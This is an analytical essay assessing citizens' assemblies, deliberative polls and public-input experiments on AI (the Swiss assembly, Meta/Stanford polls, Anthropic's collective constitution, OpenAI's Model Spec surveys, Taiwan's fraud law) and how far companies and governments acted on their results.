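The assembly met on two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, the members agreed on rules for their discussions. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, what data and energy it needs, and what Swiss researchers were doing. Two members of the Swiss parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology.

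On the second day, the members did an exercise about unequal speaking time, heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and voted on which issues mattered most. This left eight groups of issues. Two weeks later they reduced these to five and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted on them, and watched the organisers edit the wording on a large screen.

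| Issue | Proposals for society | Proposals for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Have politicians, experts and citizens oversee AI strategy together; strengthen research, including on social and ethical questions | Create a federal office for AI and new technologies; fund AI research permanently |
| Access and education | Support schools, media and associations that teach people about AI; hold local events that put human contact first | Set up pools of experts for training and prevention; spend more on sport, culture and social activities |
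| Work | Adopt protective measures and adapt training; spend some union and industry funds on retraining | Tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; support career changes, for example through unemployment insurance |
| Traceability | Create a label proving that a person made a work; let authors refuse to have AI use or modify theirs | Recognise and promote the label; strengthen copyright |
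| Responsible use | Teach people of all ages about data protection and scams | Pass laws and create an independent body to audit ethical compliance; set up a federal task force on cybercrime |

The organisers count 20 proposals, although their English translation lists only these 19.

Many of the proposals are sensible, and some are quite specific. But the report gives no vote counts, no arguments for individual proposals and no test of what members learned. So a reader can't tell whether the tax on job losses passed easily or narrowly, or whether anyone asked how a tax office would prove that AI had caused a job loss.

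In the survey taken before the assembly, 81% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely worried about hacking and other malicious uses, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 65% about privacy, 63% about AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% about job losses, and 50% about biased decisions. The assembly's proposals deal with cybercrime, fake content and jobs, but hardly with loss of control. In their preamble, the members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to decide for itself, but no proposal explains who would set these limits or how.

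The proposals contain more about sports clubs than about human control, although the organiser's own summary, EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes them as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control".

The organiser may also have influenced the proposals. One is for lasting research funding, with EPFL listed as the first example of a recipient. EPFL's AI centre organised and hosted the assembly, paid for part of it and supplied the main speaker. But the members might well have asked for the funding anyway, since 57% of survey respondents already had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 42% for the Swiss authorities, 10% for technology companies and under 2% for social media companies. An assembly with a different host and speakers could test this.

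### The Meta and Stanford polls

Deliberative polls can answer more of these questions because participants fill in the same questionnaire twice. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, who developed the method, has run at least five on AI since 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was a partner in four of them. The other, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, was about a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare.

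| Date | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | How chatbots should behave | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| October 2024 | AI agents, which carry out tasks for users | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado |
| November 2025 | AI agents | 503 in India and the United States |
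| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | 550 in India and the United States |

Participants in these polls meet by video in small groups. Software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk and steps in if anyone is abusive. The groups also put questions to panels of competing experts.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 poll, which offers the most detailed evidence. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 attended. A control group of 1,108 other interested people answered both questionnaires without deliberating.

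To isolate the effect of the event, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's average change in opinion from the participants'. They did this for 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but most of its effects were too small to detect. In the United States, only four differences were significant, and chance would produce about two.

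The most convincing result concerns chatbots' use of past conversations. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell significantly, relative to the control group, in Brazil, Spain and the United States. In the same three countries, support rose for allowing this use if users were informed and could delete the conversations. Support in Germany changed in the same directions, but not significantly. Each country had its own sample and discussions, so this is the closest the AI polls come to repeating a panel with different people and getting the same answer.

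Other results varied more between countries. After deliberating, Brazilians became less keen on chatbots presenting the views of international organisations when these conflicted with local ones, while Spaniards became keener. Both changes were significant and may reflect real differences between the countries, but a poll in only one of them would have misled readers about how deliberation changes people's views.

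Some of the apparent effect of deliberation in Germany may have been due to chance. Before anyone deliberated, German participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 proposals, perhaps because only 40% of the Germans invited turned up. Deliberation appeared to change German opinion on eight proposals. Five of those eight were among the 13, and in all five the change went in the direction that closed the earlier gap. If participants' first answers were unusually high or low partly by chance, their next answers would tend to drift back even without discussion. The Brazilian results don't follow this pattern.

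### When people without an opinion get one

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that, among the 319 American participants in the wearables poll, opposition to glasses that constantly process the wearer's surroundings and automatically determine when to record rose 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell by only 2.2 points, from 18.2% to 16.0%. The rest of the increase in opposition matches a fall in the number of people who had been in the middle or had no opinion. Helping undecided people form a view may be just what deliberation should do on a new subject, but it is different from persuading people who disagreed. The 18-point rise alone doesn't show which happened.

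The lab also had a control group for this poll but reports only how the two groups compared at the start. Without the control group's later answers, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the event rather than from something else, such as that month's news about smart glasses.

The participants' reasons were mostly relevant. Opponents of automatic recording said it would "disrespect" people who didn't want to appear on camera, and worried about leaks of sensitive footage. Supporters mentioned emergencies and help for people with poor sight or hearing. People can weigh these considerations without knowing how the software works.

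The poll's options fitted participants' views less well. Participants rated five options for who should set the rules for AI glasses in private places: users, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody. Only 15.2% wanted governments to decide, yet many said in discussion that companies and governments should provide basic privacy safeguards, especially on consent to recording. Letting users decide within a law on consent would probably have been popular, but it wasn't one of the five options. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises deliberative polls in general for restricting people to preset options, and cites sociologists who regard public opinion as partly a product of how pollsters frame their questions.

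In this case the sponsor sells AI glasses. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and probably caught any obvious bias. But a committee that checks whether each argument is fair may not notice that proposals are missing. When asked afterwards, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion software had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

### How much participants learned

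The 2023 chatbot poll and the 2025 wearables poll gave their American participants similar quiz questions.

| Share of Americans answering correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | | |
| What a chatbot "hallucination" is | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| How AI chatbots work | 29.5% | 37.3% |
| What data language models train on | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| **2025** | | |
| What "frontier AI" means | 51.2% | 78.7% |
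| What a "hallucination" is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned AI terms much better than they learned how AI works. Chang and colleagues note that the briefing material contained every answer to the 2023 quiz, yet after a weekend of discussion more than three in five American participants still couldn't identify an accurate description of how a chatbot works. Brazilian participants did slightly worse on that question after the discussion than before. Those who learned something seem mostly to have moved from "don't know" to a right answer, rather than corrected a false belief. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, Stanford CDDRL's summary of the 2024 poll, also reports that technical points remained difficult.

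These results are disappointing but not unusual enough to discredit the method. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research by Fishkin and others in which participants in deliberative polls on many subjects learned more about the subject and often changed their opinions substantially. Political opponents also moved closer together on complex policy questions, though not on issues that mainly express people's identity. It is encouraging that most questions about AI are still complex policy questions.

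Participants' limited technical knowledge matters more for some conclusions than for others. Someone who doesn't know what data a language model trains on can still judge whether she wants a stranger's glasses to film her. She is less able to judge whether a company's safety tests are good enough, because she would need to know what the tests can miss. The polls' strongest results concern consent and privacy, where ordinary experience is a good guide, so limited technical knowledge does little to undermine them. Such knowledge would matter far more if a sponsor asked a panel like this how likely AI systems are to escape human control.

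### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on principles from the public. They used Constitutional AI, a method that starts with a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for its model Claude. In this method, a grading model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely.

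Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 Americans for *Collective Constitutional AI*, roughly matching the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in trials. This made the exercise workable, but it excluded many people whom AI will affect. They also could not balance the sample by race using the recruitment company's data.

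Participants used a version of Polis, an opinion-mapping tool, in which they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups.

Turning the votes into a constitution took a long series of decisions.

1. *Examples.* The organisers began with 21 statements of their own to show people what was wanted. Seven came from Anthropic's existing constitution.

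2. *Moderation.* The Collective Intelligence Project removed or rewrote statements that were hateful, meaningless, repetitive, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. "The AI should report illegal activity" went because the model had no means of reporting anything.

3. *Selection.* The organisers ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the levels of support in the two groups. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95.

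4. *Merging and rewriting.* They combined similar statements and put them into the form that the training method used, such as "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism".

The third decision matters most. The last statements to qualify scored about 0.72, which a statement would reach with 85% support in each group (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72). That cutoff followed from the length of the document the exercise was supposed to improve on, not from a judgement that 85% was the right level of agreement for a constitution. Huang and colleagues set it this way because they feared that a constitution of very different length might disrupt the training, and they acknowledge that they had no "true" threshold to aim for.

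The cut-off also makes the result less stable than the number of votes suggests. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 surviving statements, they would have averaged only 139 votes each, about 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 voters, a level of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Half of the statements scored above 0.70, so many were probably close to the cut-off. A second sample of 1,002 Americans would very likely have kept the most popular principles but replaced many of the others.

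*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees promise in the experiment but describes it as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because a bare majority wasn't enough to adopt a principle. The consensus score protected the smaller group from principles it disliked, but gave that group no way to add principles the others disliked. It also removed real conflicts from the document. Statements that put the common good above individual rights failed, as did statements that put individual liberty above collective welfare, though a model still has to respond when a user's request sets the two against each other.

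### The two constitutions and the two models

The finished document had 75 principles against 58 in Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* puts the overlap in concepts and values at roughly 50%. The public version focused more on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to recommend good behaviour, while Anthropic's tended to forbid bad behaviour. The exact overlap figure means little, because it depends on how finely one divides ideas and because the organisers seeded the process with a few of Anthropic's own principles. Axios nevertheless took it as a sign of how far Silicon Valley is from the public.

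To test the public constitution, the researchers trained two small models, one on each document. This is a good design because the training was otherwise the same.

- The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics.
- People who chatted with them found no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.
- The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The improvement was clearest for disability and physical appearance.
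- On questions from American opinion surveys, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives.

Landemore cites the bias result as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. It is some evidence, and the large improvement on disability fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But Anthropic describes the difference as small, and it was the only clear one in the tests. In the opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers were generally less like the American public's than the standard model's were. A model can follow principles that people endorse without agreeing with them about politics, so this isn't a failure, but it shows that a constitution from the public doesn't automatically produce a model that represents the public.

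The tests also did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a probable mistake, because few of those prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles. In 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

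The experiment used models the size of Claude Instant, an early, small version of Claude, and the organisers drew one sample and produced one public constitution. When Landemore urged AI companies in August 2026 to consult the world, she still cited the 2023 model as proof that this could work and mentioned no later model trained on the public's principles. Repeating the experiment with a current model and two separate samples would show whether the fall in bias was real and whether different groups of Americans would write similar constitutions.

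### What the panels agree on

Participants repeatedly wanted disclosure and control. In the 2024 poll, majorities wanted AI agents to be open about what they do and ask for consent. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that Indians and Americans wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, and would trust it with more if it needed their final approval. The Americans in the wearables poll wanted to control when their glasses record. The Swiss members wanted a label to distinguish human work from AI's.

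This agreement is good evidence that such wishes are widespread, but weaker evidence that deliberation produced them, because most people held these views beforehand. In the Swiss survey, 90% of respondents already thought AI systems should always tell people they are talking to a machine, and 2% disagreed. Among the American participants in the wearables poll, 72.5% favoured user control before the discussions and 85.5% afterwards. An ordinary opinion poll would have found the same majorities for far less money. Deliberation adds more when it changes people's minds or helps people who had no view to form one.

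The panels are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. The same Stanford lab ran the polls on the same software, usually with the same sponsor. Many of the proposals contrast an AI system that informs its users with one that doesn't, and few people will choose not to be informed. The Collective Intelligence Project helped check the briefing material for the 2025 poll on AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, and had run the constitution exercise two years earlier. If the organisers all think of AI ethics mainly in terms of transparency and consent, the panels' conclusions will tend to be about those too.

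The organisers also decided what participants could reject. In a 2023 exercise with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project rewrote or deleted statements the company could not act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Like the Brussels jury, this process excluded the view that the technology shouldn't exist. Participants still had some independence, since the five most popular statements all came from them, although the organisers had submitted more statements than the public did.

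The most consistent finding is that people like AI better after deliberating. The Stanford lab compared ten national samples from 2023, 2024 and 2025. In every one, the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose between the start and end of the event, by anywhere from one percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. The Swiss members also left with a more favourable view. Arnesen and colleagues ran a separate poll with a control group, summarised by Stanford CDDRL, on using AI in parole decisions, refugee placement and a welfare-to-work programme. Support rose once participants had learned about each use.

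Understanding AI better may make people fear it less, but the participants didn't learn much about how it works. AI companies, an AI research centre or the same group of researchers had also helped set up the processes that produced their briefings. Even completely fair material might make AI seem more normal and useful, simply because participants spend a weekend on its applications. To tell these explanations apart, an organiser could give half of the groups an equally well-vetted briefing by AI's critics and see whether their opinions of AI still improved.

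Events outside a panel can affect opinions about AI more than the panel's discussions do. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025. Deliberation raised the 2025 figure to 47.2%, still below where the 2023 group had started. A panel's conclusions about AI may therefore go out of date within a couple of years, however carefully its members reached them.

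None of these panels had to decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for AI's benefits. They discussed chatbot behaviour, smart glasses, shopping agents and retraining. The Swiss survey comes closest, because it asked people to choose up to two priorities for the country's AI policy. Roughly 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, while 68% chose privacy. However, they answered at home, before anyone had given them evidence about either issue.

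## What companies and governments did with the results

The Swiss residents, the participants in Meta's polls and the thousand Americans who voted on principles for Claude could only advise companies and governments. The responses ranged from politely mentioning the advice to changing how a model behaves.

A sponsor *acknowledges* a conclusion when it publishes it, thanks the participants or mentions it in a speech. It *answers point by point* when it says which proposals it will act on and explains why it refuses the others. It *partly adopts* a set of proposals when it carries out some of them, or weaker versions of them. A result is *binding* when the sponsor has committed in advance to carrying it out, or at least to putting it unchanged to a parliament or a referendum. Sponsors don't have to go through these degrees in order. A company or ministry can adopt one proposal without responding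 to the rest, or respond to every proposal and adopt none.

Binding results are rare. In late 2023, nine months after it began running alignment assemblies, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that most participatory processes on AI, including its own, were advisory, depended on voluntary commitments and created "little accountability". It had tried to prevent this by first identifying a decision that somebody was about to make, then choosing the participants and questions for each exercise. This order is sensible, but the sponsor still makes the decision.

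### Adoption and influence

The share of an assembly's proposals that a government adopts doesn't show how much influence the assembly had. Suppose a government adopts 12 of an assembly's 20 proposals but would have adopted nine of them anyway. The assembly changed three decisions. If another assembly had only three of its 20 proposals adopted, but the government had previously opposed all three, that assembly would also have changed three decisions, with a quarter of the adoption rate.

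Sponsors have good reasons to adopt recommendations that match what they had already planned. They don't have to change course, and they can present an unpopular measure as the public's idea. They also choose the subject, and they're more likely to consult the public on matters where they are ready to act. A high adoption rate may therefore reflect only their choice of subject.

Influence is hard to prove. The most convincing evidence is a sponsor's change of position, especially if earlier documents show what it had intended. The case is stronger if the sponsor names the proposal as its reason, and if similar ideas that the participants didn't propose were not adopted. A process can also affect a decision without supplying the idea, for example by giving a nervous minister enough support to go ahead. That is influence too, but it is weak evidence of how well the participants reasoned.

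### One principle for Claude

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution produced the clearest case of influence on an AI company, though also one of the smallest. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the public process to the constitution for its commercial models. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic says the addition reduced stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were ones it had published in May 2023, before the experiment.

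There is good evidence that the public caused this change. Anthropic names the experiment as the source, and it had earlier cited this principle as an example of one that its own constitution didn't closely match. But the change was small, since roughly half of the public's 75 principles were new to Anthropic and the company adopted one of them.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that people in such projects supply input but have no power over the final model. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had presented the project as research and had not promised to use the results. It also had a technical reason for caution, since the only clear difference between its two test models was a small reduction in bias. Taking the principle most plausibly connected with that reduction was a reasonable use of the evidence, but much less reasonable if the document was to be treated as a constitution,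 because the public had supported balanced information just as strongly, whatever its effect on the bias score.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning to the model. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and expects to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions of the document. Landemore says "a small internal team" wrote it and objects that the company didn't ask the model's tens of millions of users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many contributors inside and outside the company. Both descriptions can be true, since a small team can take comments from many people, but neither describes a public process like the one in 2023.

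The new format also makes public influence harder to trace. Anyone could check whether a list of 58 short principles had a new entry, but in many pages of connected argument, a suggestion from the public may change a paragraph's emphasis without adding an identifiable sentence. If Anthropic repeats the experiment, it will need to publish the public's proposals beside its replies, because comparing two versions of the text won't be enough.

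Anthropic has since consulted a wider range of people, though mostly specialists. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and its choice of tests. In one discussion, scholars of character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, which led researchers to give Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, and versions with the tool built into their decision-making misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

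That is faster and more substantial uptake than most citizens' panels have achieved, probably because the scholars offered something an engineer could try the same month. A company can test a technique without giving up any control over what its model is for. Clergy and philosophers don't represent Claude's users, let alone everyone else, so the experiment is evidence for consulting people with unusual knowledge but has little bearing on whether the public has had a say.

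According to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 ordinary users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in one week. The questions included how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Companies often ask their customers such questions, and the answers can improve a product, but they aren't proposals the company has to accept or refuse.

### OpenAI's grants and its first assembly

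OpenAI began in 2023 by choosing ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and giving each $100,000 to build a prototype for collecting the public's views. Landemore is right that little came of the programme if the test is whether OpenAI used any of the prototypes on the scale of ChatGPT. But the programme did have one lasting effect inside the company. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "collective alignment" team to build on the grants, and Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote that announcement, later worked on the company's 2025 survey.

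The Collective Intelligence Project ran a separate exercise with OpenAI in June 2023, in which Americans ranked the risks of AI. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), participants worried about overreliance and misuse, and wanted regulation. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, Andresen (2023) said the list would inform the company's model evaluations and its criteria for releasing models.

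OpenAI had already discussed overreliance in the safety document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before the exercise. It has paid attention to the problem since the exercise too, but a later test for overreliance would not be evidence of the public's influence, even though it would match the public's wishes. The plan also included a step that would hide any influence. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project told Andresen that organisers can't simply ask people what evaluations they would design, so specialists have to turn the public's worries into tests. Once a worry about "relying on it too much" has become a benchmark with a technical name, only the people who made the benchmark know where it came from.

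### What OpenAI accepted and refused in 2025

OpenAI next sought public input on the Model Spec, its published document on how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025 it said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All the participants could read English, and a third of them were in the United States.

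Without having read the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

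OpenAI says people "largely agree with the Spec", which is a generous reading of that figure. Four answers make six pairs, so if the 80% counts pairs, a typical participant and the model ordered about five of the six the same way. Random rankings would agree on about three. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might also agree with people because it was trained on data about human preferences before it was given the Spec. An easy check would be to have the model rank the answers without the Spec and see how much the agreement falls.

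The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the reasons people had given. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but couldn't read hundreds of thousands of rankings. Nobody asked the participants whether the finished proposals matched what they had meant.

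OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content written for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or topic | Adopted | Clarifies an existing permission; exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups is still off limits |
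| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits OpenAI's earlier intentions, but needs more research and safeguards |

The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, while the two it held back would have altered what its models do for people. This is what one would expect from a company that keeps the final decision. OpenAI acknowledges that changes to higher-ranking rules in the Spec are less likely to succeed, and that changes to the rules it sets for the whole platform are the least likely, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

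A company can be right to refuse a popular proposal, and OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the one on tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time. A voter may see nothing wrong with an AI model adapting a campaign letter for her neighbours and still object to a campaign sending ten million such letters, each playing on the reader's particular fears. The survey didn't prompt participants to consider use on that scale. A deliberative poll would have put the objection to them and recorded whether they changed their minds, whereas OpenAI raised it itself after the survey had ended.

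*Positive Alignment* says that OpenAI rejected both proposals because of risk, but this oversimplifies what happened to the second. In October 2025, two months after the report, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company then postponed it. Even an on-time release would have been weak evidence that the public influenced the decision, because OpenAI had been considering the feature before the survey.

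OpenAI did better here than most sponsors. It published the data, admitted that so much automation might weaken the legitimacy it was looking for, and gave reasons for its main refusals, which comes fairly close to answering point by point. But it didn't commit to anything before it saw the results.

### The 2026 Model Spec

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in methods such as collective alignment to help keep "humanity in control" of how AI behaves. On 29 October it published a reorganised Model Spec, which arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

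Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the old and new texts of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line, found them similar in philosophy and in practice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes most of the edits as improvements in wording. Since the rules stayed much the same, the update isn't strong evidence that anyone outside the company changed them. Citizens' panels have repeatedly asked for honesty and control, but the Spec already required honesty when the 2025 participants agreed with it on that point.

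The new text is clearer about who is in charge. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. People who don't use OpenAI's products have no place in this chain of command, though they get some protection from the value of care, under which the model is supposed to consider the circumstances of people its work affects.

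*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that companies have explored democratic ways of governing alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them, and that companies' attempts at public-spirited governance have given way under pressure from investors and suppliers of computing power. Claude's disability principle and OpenAI's clarification are small exceptions to the lack of adoption. They don't show that such governance can withstand that pressure, because both changes required little of the companies and neither would have survived a serious commercial objection.

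### Meta's forums

Meta has brought more people together to deliberate than either company. In 2022, before its polls on generative AI, it held a forum where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Landemore admires these forums as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, and wants Meta to replace its "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" with a permanent institution. She doesn't name a product that Meta changed because of the forums.

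One of Meta's products does match a result of the 2023 poll, in which support grew for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know and can delete them. In January 2025 Meta gave its AI assistant a memory for details from users' conversations and said that users could delete the memories at any time. The forum may have encouraged Meta's designers, but the same feature would probably have appeared without it. OpenAI had started testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, with controls for viewing and deleting what it stored, so Meta had an obvious model to copy. Privacy law gave Meta a further reason to let people delete things.

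Meta could settle such questions fairly easily by publishing its plans for a feature before a forum meets and listing afterwards what it changed. Companies that don't want competitors to see their plans could deposit them with the university that runs the poll and release them a year later.

### Taiwan's law on fraudulent advertising

Supporters of alignment assemblies often cite Taiwan as the place where one led to a law. Fraudsters there had been advertising fake investments with AI-generated videos of celebrities. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, inviting people to discuss how to keep online information trustworthy. About 450 of the volunteers met online in small groups, using software from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They backed stronger duties for online platforms, such as verifying who was behind an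 advertisement.

In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, disclose who paid for an advertisement, and remove fraudulent advertisements quickly after a warning. A platform that fails to do so can share liability for the victims' losses.

Tang has often said that the assembly's ideas became law within months, and the law's timing and content both fit that account. The ministry that convened the assembly also dealt with online platforms, so the conclusions could easily reach the relevant officials. The law passed after Tang had left office, in a legislature where the opposition parties had a majority, which suggests that it had broad support.

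The main idea was older than the assembly. In 2023 the legislature had amended its law on investment advice to require disclosure of who was behind online investment advertisements, and to make platforms share liability if they left unlawful ones up. The 2024 act extended that approach to fraudulent advertising in general. By then, scams had also angered so many people that legislators of any party had reason to act.

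The assembly therefore probably didn't invent the policy. It may well have helped the government go further and faster, by showing that a cross-section of the public would accept strict rules for platforms after hearing the objections. Platforms could otherwise have said that users would resent such rules as censorship. Drafts of the bill from before March 2024 would be the best evidence of whether the policy came from the assembly. If they already contained the general duty to verify advertisers, the assembly contributed little more than support for it.

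People who work on these processes tend to describe their effects more confidently than that. In a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of talks and meetings, a host calls the alignment assemblies "pivotal in shaping AI policy". That description is only useful if somebody can say which policy would have been different without the assemblies.

### Two expert bodies

Governments have given AI experts a more permanent role than they have given citizens. After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. About 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026.

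About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what the report would say. Governments have more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line. That process is slow and tends to soften the text, but no government can easily disown the result. The AI report's writers have more freedom, but governments are less committed to what it says.

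The report also makes no policy recommendations for governments to adopt or reject, so its uptake can only consist of citation and use. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, cites it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers many of the same dangers, including AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of human control. But Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and he and his colleagues would have brought the same knowledge to it without the report. The overlap therefore shows the influence of a community of experts more than the influence of the report itself.

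The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Candidates applied through an open call, the secretary-general proposed a list of members, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes a yearly report, meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and presents it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups.

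In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Because every member state could take part in the vote, the panel has a better claim to speak for the world's governments than the *International AI Safety Report* has. But even a fair appointment procedure did not win over the United States, the government whose cooperation matters most. The country has most of the leading AI companies, and it formally objected to the panel before reading any of its work.

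Neither body can make a government act, but the scientific panel has a fixed place on the Global Dialogue's agenda every year, and governments have to hear its findings.

### The campaign for a citizens' track

Campaigners want citizens to have a comparable role. Citizens' Track on AI calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of" international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, acts as its temporary secretariat.

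The campaign launched a white paper and held events in Geneva around the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, including practical steps to support a citizens' track. These recommendations suggest that the campaign had gained access and attention in Geneva but not yet a formal role, since it was still explaining how to create one. By September it was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

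The toolkit may be useful, but the campaign still has much to achieve. A local group can hold an excellent assembly on AI with no assurance that any delegate will read its conclusions. A modest first demand would be a rule that the dialogue's chairs reply in writing to the conclusions of any assembly that meets published standards. This would require little of governments, and campaigners would learn something even from a refusal.

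### How often authorities adopt proposals

Too few processes have covered AI to give a meaningful rate of adoption, but citizens' panels on other subjects, such as planning, health and transport, provide a rough comparison.

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) collected 289 deliberative processes from 1986 to 2019. It had information on what happened to the recommendations for only 55 of these processes. In 76% of those, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they had carried out none.

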